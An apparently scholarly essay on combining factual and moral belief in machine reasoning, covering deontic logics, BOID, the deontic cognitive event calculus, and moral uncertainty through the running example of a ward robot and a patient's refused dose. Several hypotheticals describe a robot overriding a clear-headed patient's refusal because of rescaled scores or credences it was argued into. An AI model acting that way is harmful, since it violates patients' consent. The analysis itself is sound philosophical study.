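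Lewis's troublesome evidence, that A and A° are not both true, rules out one of the four combinations of their truth values, as "either he is not in pain or we ought to treat him" did, so it isn't purely factual. Bradley and List say there is no reason to expect invariance after evidence like this. In their example, an athlete who is good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres would like the decathlon's scoring to favour jumpers. If she learns that she will sprint well, she may reasonably come to prefer scoring that favours sprinters.

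Suppose a robot has credence ¼ in each of four pairs, which combine a fact (the patient is in pain or he isn't) with a rulebook (one requires relieving pain, the other doesn't). Its credence in the rulebook requiring relief is then ½. When the consultant says that the chart note can't be right, this rules out the pair in which the patient is in pain and relief isn't required, so the credence rises to ⅔. If the robot then learns that the patient is in pain, the credence should rise to 1. A robot that kept separate probability tables for facts and norms would have stored the ⅔ correctly, but learning about the pain would change only its table of facts. It would still give a one-in-three chance that nobody need treat him.

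## How can one formal model hold both what is true and what ought to be done?

The simplest formal model of factual and normative belief uses two functions. One assigns "true" or "false" to a proposition, and the other assigns "ought" or "ought not" to an act. A robot can store each function as a table. It might mark "the patient in room 14 is awake" as "true" in one table and "force pills on a patient" as "ought not" in the other. This is easy to program, and a technician can correct one table without touching the other. But neither table can hold a statement that joins a fact to a norm with "or", and the tables make the two functions look more alike than they are.

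### Where the parallel breaks

A proposition that isn't true is false, but an act that isn't obligatory needn't be forbidden. For example, a robot may have no duty to bring a patient the newspaper and no duty to keep it from her. So "it's not the case that the robot ought to bring the paper" and "the robot ought not to bring the paper" are different claims, and a function with two outputs can't represent the difference between them.

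Olson's third status, "optional", covers acts like bringing the newspaper. He also defines a weaker status for each pair of the three. A permissible act is obligatory or optional, an omissible act is optional or impermissible, and a non-optional act is obligatory or impermissible. The non-optional status comes up in practice. For example, a ward manager might tell the robot that nobody may decide for themselves whether bed rails are up or down at night, but forget to say which is required.

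"Optional" has no counterpart on the factual side, because "true" and "false" already cover every proposition. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) uses models that give each atomic proposition the value 1 (true), 0 (false) or u (unknown). A later model refines an earlier one if it keeps every 1 and 0 and fills in some of the u's. "Unknown" therefore marks a gap that new information might fill, whereas a robot that believes the newspaper is optional has no such gap. The robot does have a gap if it has never considered whether it may read a patient's letters aloud to her, and what it learns could fill that gap with "obligatory", "forbidden" or "optional".

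| State of the robot | "She is awake" | "Bring her the newspaper" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts | true | obligatory |
| Rejects | false | forbidden |
| Has settled on neither | no such state | optional |
| Has no view | unknown | unknown |

The last two rows call for different behaviour. If an act is optional, the robot can go by convenience or by what the patient would like. If it has no view, it should probably ask somebody. (It may also have partial evidence, which Olson's deontic belief functions represent as weights on sets of the three statuses.)

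Combining sentences causes another difficulty. The truth of "she is in bed or in the bathroom" depends only on whether each half is true, but whether an either-or act is optional or obligatory depends on more than the status of each half. Suppose bringing tea and bringing coffee are each optional. Bringing one or the other is then optional if patients needn't have a drink, but obligatory if the ward requires a hot drink for everyone at four. Belief works the same way. The robot may have no view on whether the patient is in bed and none on whether she is in the bathroom, yet be certain that she is in one of the two. Obligation is therefore more like belief than like truth, and logicians model obligation and belief with the same device.

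### Two relations between worlds

The device is the possible world, a complete way that things might be. An agent believes p if p is true in every world compatible with what it believes. For obligation, logicians add a relation that picks out, for each world x, the worlds that are morally acceptable from the standpoint of x. As Olson sets out the standard definitions:

- Obl(b) is true at x if b is true in every world acceptable from x.
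- Imp(b) is true at x if b is false in every world acceptable from x.
- Opt(b) is true at x if b is true in some world acceptable from x and false in another.

This solves the puzzle about drinks. Under the ward's four o'clock rule, some acceptable worlds have tea, some have coffee, and all have at least one of the two, so each drink is optional but having at least one is obligatory.

Agent designers can put the same relation into a logic of action. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) works in the situation calculus, a formalism for describing how actions turn one situation into another. It adds a relation O(s′, s), which holds when s′ is "deontically accessible" from s. A door d ought to be locked in situation s if it is locked in every accessible situation:

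(∀s′) O(s′, s) ⊃ locked(d, s′)

The relation is a fluent, meaning it can change from one situation to the next. The robot can therefore acquire a duty during its shift, for example when a nurse assigns it another room.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* notes that if p is necessary in the ordinary sense, then p is true. Belief and obligation do not imply truth, because beliefs can be mistaken and people can break norms.

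A model with both relations can also represent duties to believe and beliefs about duties. Let B mean "the robot believes that" and let g be "the patient gets her dose".

- **B Obl(g)**: the robot believes that she ought to get it. Start from any world compatible with the robot's beliefs, move to any world acceptable from there, and she gets her dose.
- **Obl(B g)**: the robot ought to believe that she gets it. In every acceptable world the robot has this belief. A robot that watches her swallow the pills may have such a duty as a matter of good record-keeping, even if nobody should have given them to her.
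- **¬B Obl(g)**: the robot does not believe that she ought to get it. This is true of a robot that thinks the dose is forbidden, of one that thinks it is optional, and of one that has never heard of the patient.
- **B ¬Obl(g)**: the robot believes that it's not the case that she ought to get it. This excludes the robot that has never heard of her.

English blurs these distinctions. People often take "the robot doesn't think she ought to get the dose" to mean that the robot thinks she ought not to get it, which is a fifth claim, B Imp(g). A nurse who reads the sentence in a handover note can't tell whether the robot has a reason for withholding the dose or has no entry for her.

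Like Gibbard's pairs, the combined model has room for the consultant's remark, which it represents as B(¬pain ∨ Obl(treat)).

The device has unwanted consequences. Under the principle Olson calls inheritance, if p entails q, then Obl(p) entails Obl(q), so a robot with a duty to give the pill also has a duty to give it or flush it down the sink. The Danish jurist Alf Ross objected to a similar example, in which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. Belief has the same problem, since an agent modelled this way believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Conflicting norms cause a worse problem. If a ward's rules both require and forbid an act, no world is acceptable, and by the definition above every act becomes obligatory. Standard deontic logic avoids this by assuming that at least one world is always acceptable, so it cannot describe a ward whose rules conflict.

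### Jørgensen's dilemma

The worlds model gives Obl(g) a truth value at every world, as though it were a sentence like "she is awake". The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen explained in 1937–38 why this is a problem. Logicians define validity in terms of truth, but commands and other norms seem to be neither true nor false, so they can't be premises or conclusions of a valid inference. Yet people reason with them all the time. For example, "Offer water to every patient who is awake. The patient in room 14 is awake. So offer her water" looks valid.

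In their attempt to repair deontic logic, Makinson and van der Torre (2007) hold that people can obey or break a norm, and can judge a legal norm by a moral one, but cannot sensibly call a norm true or false. They complain that most work on deontic logic ignores this distinction between norms and statements that can be true or false. If norms are neither, it is unclear how logic can apply to them. Cognitivists can reject this dilemma for moral judgments, but it remains for ward regulations and nurses' orders, which even a cognitivist may regard as neither true nor false and which a hospital robot has to reason from every day. *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions* offers a way out for these too, since ordinary logic applies to a normative proposition that an order has made true.

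Jørgensen suggested two solutions, according to Hilpinen (2006). Logicians could define the validity of reasoning with imperatives indirectly, through related statements that are true or false, or they could widen the notion of valid inference so that it no longer depends on truth.

Von Wright's norm-propositions are suitable related statements, and the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin built a theory of legal systems on them. If the ward's code is a set of norms that people have issued, "the code requires staff to call a nurse" is true when this follows from what the norms prescribe and false otherwise, so ordinary logic applies to it. If the code is badly drafted, "the code requires b" and "the code requires not-b" can both be true without contradiction, whereas in standard deontic logic the two obligations would contradict each other. The approach also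 separates two senses of "allowed", which match the earlier distinction between "optional" and "no view". The code may contain a norm that permits reading letters aloud, or it may merely contain no norm against it.

*Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* argues that imperatives have no logic and that the belief in one comes from a mistaken parallel with statements. People can still reason about what they ought to do according to given imperatives, and a deontic logic that describes those imperatives is enough to explain their reasoning.

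The drawback of this approach is that every conclusion is factual. "According to the ward's code, the robot ought to call a nurse" is a fact about a document. The robot could just as validly derive what another hospital's code requires, but acting on that code would be a serious fault. Something outside the logic has to make the robot act on its own ward's code.

The wider notion of inference avoids that extra step. Alchourrón and Antonio Martino proposed in 1990 that logicians treat consequence as basic instead of defining it through truth. *Lógica deóntica y verdad* (2006), which discusses the proposal, explains that norms could then have a logic without having truth values. This leaves open what makes one norm a consequence of another. Input/output logic, which Makinson and van der Torre introduced in 2000, gives an answer that can be run as a program.

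### Norms as pairs

In input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), read as "given a, it ought to be that x". Both a and x are ordinary formulas and can be true or false. The pair itself has no truth value, and no one can negate it or put it after "if". An agent has a set of norms N and a set of facts A, and an output operator computes its obligations, out(N, A). Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, gives the simplest operator as

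out<sub>1</sub>(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))

where Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows logically from A. The robot works from the inside out. It draws all the conclusions it can from its facts, finds the norms whose conditions are among them, collects the duties in those norms, and draws all the conclusions it can from the duties. The middle step is factual detachment, in which a fact triggers a duty.

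In input/output logic, the pair (a, x) resembles the implication "if a then x" but keeps duties separate from facts. Suppose a robot has the norm (⊤, ¬force). ⊤ is a condition that always holds, so the norm means that nobody should ever force pills on a patient. A nurse then does so, and the robot records the fact force. If the norm were an implication, it would yield ¬force, which contradicts the record, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Input/output logic keeps force among the facts and ¬force among the duties, so the robot can record the violation and go on reasoning.

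Facts don't turn into duties either. If the patient's refusal triggers a duty to call a nurse, the output contains the call but not the refusal, so the robot never concludes that the patient ought to refuse. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) identifies this as the feature that separates input/output logics from older rule-based languages such as logic programming, which include the input in the output.

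Suppose the robot has three facts, due (a dose is due), awake (the patient is awake) and refused (she has refused it). It has two norms:

1. (due ∧ awake ∧ ¬refused, give), so it ought to give a due dose to a patient who is awake and hasn't refused.
2. (refused, call), so it ought to call a nurse if she refuses.

The table shows what the robot ought to do in the original case, after we change one fact, and after we restore that fact and change one norm.

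| Case | Facts | Norms | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | due, awake, refused | 1 and 2 | call a nurse |
| One fact changed | due, awake, ¬refused | 1 and 2 | give the dose |
| One norm changed | due, awake, refused | 1 and (refused, ¬give) | don't give the dose |

In the starting case the robot has no duty either to give the dose or to withhold it. If its builders let it do anything that no norm forbids, it could call a nurse and then give the drug to a patient who has said no. Changing the norm closes this loophole, but adding a fact would not. The builders could instead close it with a general rule that whatever the norms don't permit is forbidden. Olson implemented his reasoner under both this rule and its opposite.

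A missing fact is a different case from a false one. Suppose the robot hasn't asked the patient whether she refuses the dose, so its list of facts contains neither refused nor ¬refused. Then out<sub>1</sub> yields no duty, because neither condition follows from the facts. Steen's second operator, out<sub>2</sub>, adds reasoning by cases. If she refuses, the robot ought to call, and if she doesn't, it ought to give the dose, so it ought to do one or the other. This conclusion is correct, and the robot can tell from the two cases that it needs to ask whether she refuses.

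The inner Cn means that a norm applies in every situation that includes its condition. Olson calls these situations the norm's activation grounds. In his example, a ban on yelling in the library still holds for someone who is in the library and wearing clothes. This is usually what one wants, but a norm about refusals will also apply when a patient refuses treatment that a court has ordered. If the court order is an exception, someone has to write it into the norm's condition.

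### When a duty is already broken

Suppose we add a third norm, (call, wait), by which a robot that calls a nurse ought to wait at the door. In the starting case, out<sub>1</sub> yields only the duty to call. The duty to wait follows once the robot has called, because call is then a fact. The operator out<sub>3</sub>, "reusable output", feeds duties back in as if the robot had already met them, so it yields both duties at once. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) points out that this amounts to deontic detachment, in which one duty triggers another. This helps with planning because the robot learns early that calling will keep it from its round.

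Reusable output goes wrong when the robot won't meet an earlier duty. Roderick Chisholm's 1963 example, in Steen's version, has three norms. You ought to help your neighbour. If you help him, you ought to tell him you're coming. If you don't help him, you ought not to tell him you're coming. The only fact is that you don't help. Reusable output feeds the duty to help back in as an input and derives that you ought to tell him you're coming. From the fact that you don't help, it also derives that you ought not to tell him. The output is contradictory and therefore contains every formula.

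Constrained input/output logic handles this by removing as few norms as possible to make the output consistent with the facts. Here it only has to remove the norm to help. Nothing then triggers the norm about telling him, and the remaining norm yields the sensible answer that you ought not to tell him. Steen notes that the duty to help is then missing from the output, although in principle it is still in force. The output is right for deciding what to do next, but not for working out what you have done wrong. A robot could use out<sub>1</sub> to work that out, since in this case it yields both the duty to help and the duty not to tell.

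There may also be several ways to remove as few norms as possible. Suppose one norm requires quiet at night, another requires an alarm when a patient falls, and a patient falls at night. Dropping either norm restores consistency. A "credulous" robot accepts whatever follows from at least one of the remaining sets of norms, so it has both a duty to be quiet and a duty to sound the alarm. A "sceptical" robot accepts only what follows from all of them, so it has neither duty. Neither approach settles whether the robot should sound the alarm unless someone ranks the norms.

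Steen's program, *rio*, implements these operators by translating them into satisfiability problems, where the task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false makes a formula true. Earlier methods mostly check whether a proposed duty follows from the norms. With those methods, an agent in an unfamiliar situation would have to guess its duties and check each one, and might miss an important one. *rio* instead computes a finite list of duties from which all the others follow.

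Input/output logic keeps norms out of the language of facts, so the consultant's remark is neither a fact nor a pair. A robot that believes only that remark must keep several candidate sets of norms and remember which facts go with which. Input/output logic therefore suits an agent that is sure of its norms, while the model with two relations suits one that isn't, provided its builders accept treating norms as true or false.

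### Beliefs before obligations: the BOID architecture

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) represents beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires (BOID) as separate components, each a set of conditional rules. *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) describes the core challenge of the design as resolving conflicts among the four.

The agent starts with a set of observations that nothing can override. A rule is applicable if its condition is in the set and the negation of its conclusion isn't. The agent applies the applicable rule with the highest priority, adds the conclusion to the set, and repeats this until no rule is applicable. In the basic version, every rule in one component ranks above every rule in another, so the order of the components describes the agent. Of the 24 possible orders, Broersen and colleagues keep only the six that put beliefs first,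 and they call these agents realistic. Among them, agents that put obligations before desires are social, and agents that do the reverse are selfish.

Suppose the robot sees that the lift is out of order. Its belief component has the rule that if the lift is out, the pills won't arrive by eight, and its obligation component has the rule that the pills ought to arrive by eight. A realistic robot applies the belief rule first and adds "the pills won't arrive by eight". The obligation rule then no longer applies, so the robot doesn't adopt the goal of getting the pills there by eight. If it applied the obligation rule first, it would add "the pills arrive by eight", which would block the belief rule, and it would plan for a delivery that can't happen. Broersen and colleagues call this wishful thinking, following a point Richmond Thomason made about desires. On their account, a conflict between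 a belief and an obligation means that someone has already violated the obligation.

The result doesn't record the violation, though, because a blocked rule adds nothing to the set. If the ward wants the robot to warn someone, it needs another obligation rule, such as "if the pills won't arrive by eight, tell the nurse". The robot will apply this rule because its condition is now in the set.

The components are separate, but their results all go into one set. In one of their examples, the agent intends to go to a conference, is obliged not to spend too much, wants a good hotel, and believes that the secretary has booked an expensive flight. The social agent ends up with a cheap hotel and the selfish agent with a better one. In the social agent's final set, "expensive ticket" comes from a belief and "not too much money" from an obligation, but nothing in the set marks the difference, so a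 reader would have to trace the rules to tell which is which. In their 2005 paper, Broersen and colleagues recognise the danger in passing beliefs along. A person may want to go to the dentist and believe that it will hurt, without wanting the pain. They think it makes sense for a belief component to include its observations in its output, but less sense for an obligation component to include beliefs.

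Conflicts can also arise within a single component. In the 2001 paper, an agent has reason to believe that the porch light is off, because it asked its daughter to turn it off, and reason to believe that it is on, because it was on when the agent last saw it. Another agent ought to be both honest and polite, but can't be both. Broersen and colleagues remark that an agent can settle a conflict between beliefs by looking. They suggest no similar way to settle the conflict between honesty and politeness, and it's hard to see what observation could settle it.

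### Both in one language: the deontic cognitive event calculus

The deontic cognitive event calculus, unlike BOID, puts everything into one logical language with a separate operator for each attitude. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, write B(a, t, φ) for "agent a believes φ at time t" and O(a, t, φ, χ) for "if φ, then a ought at t to see to χ", where χ must be doing or not doing some action. Other operators cover knowledge, desire, intention and communication. Any formula can go inside B, including one that begins with O, so the language distinguishes a duty from a belief in a duty.

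They reject possible worlds and hold that an operator's rules of inference give its meaning. They also explain why belief and knowledge need their own operators. Suppose an agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, and Moe owns the knife, but the agent doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, one could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and wrongly conclude that the agent knows Moe is the killer. The same applies to normative beliefs. The robot may believe that it ought to obey the ward manager without believing that it ought to obey the woman in the corridor, even if she is the ward manager.

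One rule leads from duties to intentions:

B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)), O(a, t, φ, χ) ⊢ I(a, t, χ)

For the rule to produce an intention, the agent must believe that the condition holds, believe that it has the duty, and actually have the duty. A robot that mishears "yes" as "no" will still form the intention to call a nurse, because the rule requires only that it believe there was a refusal. A robot that believes in a duty that doesn't exist won't form the intention by this rule. This safeguard depends on the source of the third premise, which in practice is whatever the builders wrote down as the agent's real duties. In their simulations, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord manually enter the duty to save two people from a runaway trolley, but say they would rather have the agent derive it from something more basic.

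None of the rules Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list ranks belief against obligation. In the broken lift example, the robot believes that the pills are due and that it ought to deliver them by eight, and it really ought to, so the rule yields the intention to deliver them by eight. The robot's belief that this is impossible isn't among the premises, so it doesn't block the conclusion. A BOID robot drops the goal, but this one keeps the duty and intends to do what it believes it can't. This is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere in the paper that a rational agent's intentions depend partly on how likely it thinks success is. Their example is that few people intend to win a million dollars, however much they would like the money. A builder could add a premise that the agent doesn't believe the act to be impossible, but would then have to decide, as with BOID, what the robot should do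 about the duty it can't meet.

No part of the calculus can handle uncertainty, as they acknowledge. If the patient mumbles and the robot is 60% sure that she said no, it has to round this to either a belief or no belief before it can apply any of the rules.

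## How do the two combine in a decision, and can behaviour reveal which one was wrong?

Decision theory lets a robot that is 60% sure a patient said no act on that probability, weighing what is at stake if she did and if she didn't, instead of treating the refusal as certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case by Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, can treat a patient's skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it without curing it, or with B or C. One of B and C would cure him and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. Jill ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would do better.

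Jill is uncertain only about facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, apply the same method to uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. They call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its choiceworthiness. Where one scale fits all the theories, they argue, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. For an agent that is unsure of both the facts and the theories, the formula is

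EC(a) = Σ<sub>s</sub> Σ<sub>T</sub> C(s) × C(T) × CW<sub>T</sub>(a, s)

Here s is a possible situation, T is a moral theory, C is the agent's credence, and CW<sub>T</sub>(a, s) is how choiceworthy the act a is in s according to T. Multiplying C(s) by C(T) assumes that learning the facts wouldn't change the agent's credence in any theory. A robot that has heard the consultant say "that can't be right" needs a single credence for each pair of a situation and a theory, instead of the product of two.

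### The refusal in room 14

The patient in room 14 has refused her dose. The robot has credence 0.7 that she refused because she is confused and 0.3 that she is clear-headed. It also has credence 0.6 in a strict rulebook, under which staff must always respect refusals, and 0.4 in a lenient one, under which staff must respect a refusal only if the patient is clear-headed and ought to treat confused patients. The table shows the scores for giving her the drug. Leaving the tray scores 0 in every case.

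| | Confused (0.7) | Clear-headed (0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict rulebook (0.6) | credence 0.42, score −10 | credence 0.18, score −10 |
| Lenient rulebook (0.4) | credence 0.28, score +10 | credence 0.12, score −10 |

Giving the drug scores −4.2 − 1.8 + 2.8 − 1.2 = −4.4, so the robot leaves the tray. With these numbers, no medical assessment could change its decision. Even if it became certain that she was confused, giving the drug would score 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2. A change in its normative beliefs could change the decision, because giving the drug becomes the better option once the robot's credence in the lenient rulebook passes about 0.71.

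The result depends on how the two rulebooks' scores are scaled relative to each other, which neither the robot's facts nor its rulebooks settle. Suppose we multiply every score in the lenient rulebook by five, so that +10 becomes +50 and −10 becomes −50. A robot using only that rulebook would make the same choices as before, even when unsure of the patient's state of mind. But the lenient rulebook now contributes 0.4 × (0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50) = 8 to the total, while the strict one still contributes −6. Giving the drug therefore scores +2, and the robot overrides the refusal even though its credences have not changed.

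MacAskill and colleagues call this the arbitrary unit argument and take it seriously. On the usual account, the gap between options X and Y is as large as the gap between Y and Z if a guarantee of Y is as good as an even chance of X or Z. A theory's ranking of such gambles fixes its numbers except for the zero point and the unit, much as we can measure the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. We can compare those two scales by putting both thermometers in the same water, but it is unclear what would let us compare the units of two moral theories.

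One proposal is to put the two rulebooks on a common scale by matching them where they agree. If both treat overriding a clear-headed refusal as equally bad, matching them there gives the table's original numbers and the decision to leave the tray outside. This works when the rulebooks differ on a single point. It fails if one treats overriding a clear refusal as ten times as bad as missing a dose and the other treats it as twice as bad, because matching them on refusals would then produce a different scale from matching them on missed doses.

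Ted Lockhart proposed instead that in each choice the gap between the best and worst options should be the same size for every theory. Averaged over the facts, the gap between giving and leaving is 10 on the strict rulebook and 4 on the lenient one. Stretching the 4 to 10 makes the expected value of giving, relative to leaving, −6 + 4 = −2, so the robot leaves the tray. With only two options, this method always sides with the theories that have more total credence. One objection, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that the exchange rate between theories then varies from one choice to the next. An agent can make a series of choices that is worse, on every theory it takes seriously, than another series it could have made. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord keep the rate constant by equalising the variance of each theory's scores across all possible options, but they then need a non-arbitrary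 way of weighting infinitely many options.

Some philosophers conclude that amounts of value can't be compared across moral theories. Brian Hedden's example, which MacAskill and colleagues discuss, compares total utilitarianism, which maximises the sum of happiness, with average utilitarianism. A policy would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, an agent should adopt the policy unless it is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. MacAskill and colleagues reply that such cases show only that some comparisons fail. Killing animals seems clearly more wrong if they have rights than if they don't, and a person who says so is comparing two moral views.

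Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that expected choiceworthiness also inherits a problem from expected value theory, in which unlikely possibilities with huge stakes determine the decision. If the robot gave credence 0.001 to a doctrine that scores a missed dose at −1,000,000, that doctrine alone would add 1,000 points in favour of forcing the drug on the patient, and nothing in the table could outweigh it.

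The rulebooks in the last section mark acts as obligatory, impermissible or optional, without giving them scores. Many moral theories that people hold do the same. A Kantian, for example, doesn't claim that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. The robot's builders would have to assign scores themselves to use the formula, or else use a method modelled on voting, in which each theory only ranks the options.

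In practice, a further option may make the scale matter less. Suppose the robot can also call a nurse to sit with the patient and ask again. On the strict rulebook this scores −1, because it puts a little pressure on someone who has already said no. On the lenient rulebook it scores +8 if she is confused, since she will probably accept the pills from the nurse, and −1 if she isn't. Its expected score is 1.52 on the original scale and 10 after we multiply the lenient scores by five. Calling the nurse has the highest expected score in both cases, and would for any multiplier above about 0.28. Yet some other act scores higher in each of the four cells of the table, so the robot, like Jill, ought to do something that it knows isn't the best.

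### Is a guess about morals like a guess about facts?

MacAskill and colleagues defend this kind of hedging with a case they build on Jackson's. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. If she gives it all to the human, he survives with welfare 50. If she gives it all to the chimpanzee, it recovers completely, with welfare 100. If she splits the vial, each survives with welfare 49. She is certain that welfare adds up, but thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Splitting the drug has an expected score of 73.5, compared with 50 for either alternative. Splitting is slightly wrong on both views, but each alternative is very wrong on one of them, and it seems reckless to risk that.

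The simplest alternative to the formula is to follow the theory with the most credence. The robot would then follow the strict rulebook and leave the tray. But suppose it notices that "refusals must always be respected" comes in two versions, which differ only about refusals that patients wrote down years ago. If it gives each version 0.3, the lenient rulebook, at 0.4, now has the most credence. On that rulebook alone, giving the drug scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4, so the robot would force the pills on the patient because of a distinction that has nothing to do with her. Choosing the act most likely to be right avoids this, because the result doesn't depend on how the theories are divided. But this rule ignores how wrong an act might be, so it gives Susan no reason to split the vial.

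The main argument for treating factual and normative uncertainty alike is that we don't use one decision theory for biology and another for chemistry. MacAskill and colleagues defend treating them alike even if moral truths are necessarily true, so that no chance is involved. They compare the thousandth digit of π, which is either necessarily a 7 or necessarily not. Someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is a 7.

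They also describe Sophie, who is sure that she ought not to eat persons but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether this is because she doesn't know what chickens experience or because she doesn't know which experiences make something a person. If only factual uncertainty mattered to her decision, she would have to find out which kind hers was before deciding whether to eat chicken. The robot might be in the same position if a trusted doctor told it only that the refusal in room 14 is 72% likely to count.

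Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject the parallel. They hold that what an agent ought to do depends on its factual beliefs and on the correct moral principles, not on its opinions about those principles. Weatherson's best-known argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, is that a good person cares about the patient's pain and wishes, whereas someone who hedges between moral theories cares about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. He considers this second motive a fetish. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a conscientious person can care about both. They add that Weatherson himself allows that someone may reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly, and that this is a moral risk.

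Weatherson also argues that the project leads to an infinite regress. An agent unsure which theory is correct may also be unsure how to handle that uncertainty, then unsure how to handle the second uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody is uncertain at every level, since people can hardly make sense of the fourth. For a robot, the regress has to stop somewhere, because its program must contain a last rule that it applies without question. The regress is therefore more of a problem for the robot's builders, who have to choose that rule, than for the robot.

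Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, compares two people with the same credences. Barbara, a police officer with poor aim, has promised to practise at the shooting range today. She is 90% sure that the range is empty and 10% sure that a cleaner is working behind the targets. She shouldn't shoot. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure that he ought to, but he has been listening to a speaker who says that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong, and he is 10% sure that the speaker is right. Treating this like Barbara's risk would mean that he should break his promise, if he thinks the wrong would be grave enough. Harman says he should teach her. He knows everything relevant about his daughter, and refusing would be treating her badly because she is female.

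The two positions give the robot different instructions. On Harman's view, the robot ought to use only the row of the table that is actually correct. If the strict rulebook is correct, it ought to leave the tray, and if the lenient one is correct, it ought to give the drug, since +4 is greater than 0. Its confidence in each rulebook (0.6 and 0.4) no longer matters, but its factual probabilities (0.7 and 0.3) still do. However, the builders can't tell which row is correct. They have only their own moral opinions to go on, and if they program just one row, they have followed their favourite theory.

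Harman can explain some cases where moral credences seem to matter. If an adviser with sound moral views tells someone that a button is 10% likely to be gravely wrong to press, this is evidence about what the button does, perhaps that it kills someone. Hesitating to press it is then ordinary caution about facts. The same might be true of the doctor's 72%. Abelard Podgorski's opposing argument, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that when an agent's moral and factual beliefs depend on each other, rules that ignore the moral beliefs sometimes recommend acts that the agent can be certain are worse than an alternative.

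Bob's case is persuasive because readers are confident that the speaker is wrong. It is a weaker argument about people who can't tell whether the speaker is, as in Susan's case. But it does show a problem with the formula, which gives weight to whatever the agent finds plausible. An agent surrounded by bad advice will hedge towards it, and a robot with adjustable credences in its rulebooks could be talked into forcing drugs on people.

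### Does moral ignorance excuse?

*Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman 2011) starts from an easy case. Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, thinking it is sugar, and may well be blameless for poisoning him. Harman rejects Gideon Rosen's view that moral ignorance can excuse in the same way. On Rosen's view, someone who doesn't believe that an act is wrong, and hasn't been careless in forming her beliefs, is blameless for doing it.

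Harman's 2015 paper turns this into an argument against moral hedging. If people ought to act on their moral credences, then those who are certain of a false morality ought to act on it and aren't to blame for doing so. She thinks they are to blame. One of her examples is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect the family's finances. He knows that he is killing innocent people, and Harman thinks this is enough to make him blameworthy.

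Anne's case doesn't count against Harman's view, because two principles explain it equally well. On the first, people are blameworthy only if they know about the features that make their act wrong. On the second, they must also know that those features make it wrong. Anne doesn't know that she is poisoning anyone, so both principles excuse her. Only the second excuses Max. Harman sees no reason to prefer the second, and explains blame by whether people care enough about what matters, such as whether someone dies. On her account, Max doesn't care enough, and his false moral belief is itself a way of not caring.

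MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone does not excuse anyone. In their example, Susan did her best to find out what was right, considered the evidence, and chose the least risky act. They say an agent like that has done all that we can expect. Harman doubts that effort is enough to excuse someone, because ethics is hard, and a person could think about it a normal amount, listen to the arguments against him, and still end up with Max's view.

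Two nurses on a hospital ward each gave a drug to a patient who had refused it. One misheard "no" as "now", while the other heard correctly but thought that refusals don't matter. Nearly everybody would excuse the first nurse if she had listened carefully, but Rosen and Harman disagree about whether anything could excuse the second. To apply either view, the hospital has to know which nurse made which mistake. It can ask them, but if it only has a record of what they did, it may not be able to tell.

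### Two robots, one wrong act

The formula multiplies credences by scores, so an observer who sees only the choice sees at most the effect of the product. Suppose a clear-headed patient refuses a dose. Three robots all use the lenient rulebook, and each values a dose taken at 5, whatever her state of mind. Each weighs this against the badness of overriding a clear-headed refusal, multiplied by its credence that her refusal is clear-headed.

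| Robot | Credence that she is clear-headed | Badness of overriding | Expected cost | Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | leaves the tray |
| Bad microphone | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | gives the drug |
| Weak rule | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | gives the drug |

Suppose a patient refuses a dose of medicine. One robot has a bad microphone, catches only half of what she says and takes her for confused. Another hears her well but gives her refusal too little weight. Both assign an expected cost of 4 to overriding her and a benefit of 5 to the dose, so both wrongly give it. Changing the value of the dose wouldn't distinguish them, because each gives any dose worth more than 4 and withholds any worth less. Expected cost is credence multiplied by badness, so halving a robot's credence that her refusal is valid and doubling the badness it assigns to overriding a valid refusal leaves its choices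 the same.

Other choices might separate them. Suppose she wants to go to the garden alone, which is worth 3 if she is clear-headed and −3 if she is confused. The robot with the weak rule opens the door and the one with the bad microphone doesn't. But this reveals the difference in credence only if both robots put the same value on a trip to the garden. For any credences C, and any others C′ that rule out none of the same situations, we can define new scores

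CW′(a, s) = CW(a, s) × C(s) / C′(s)

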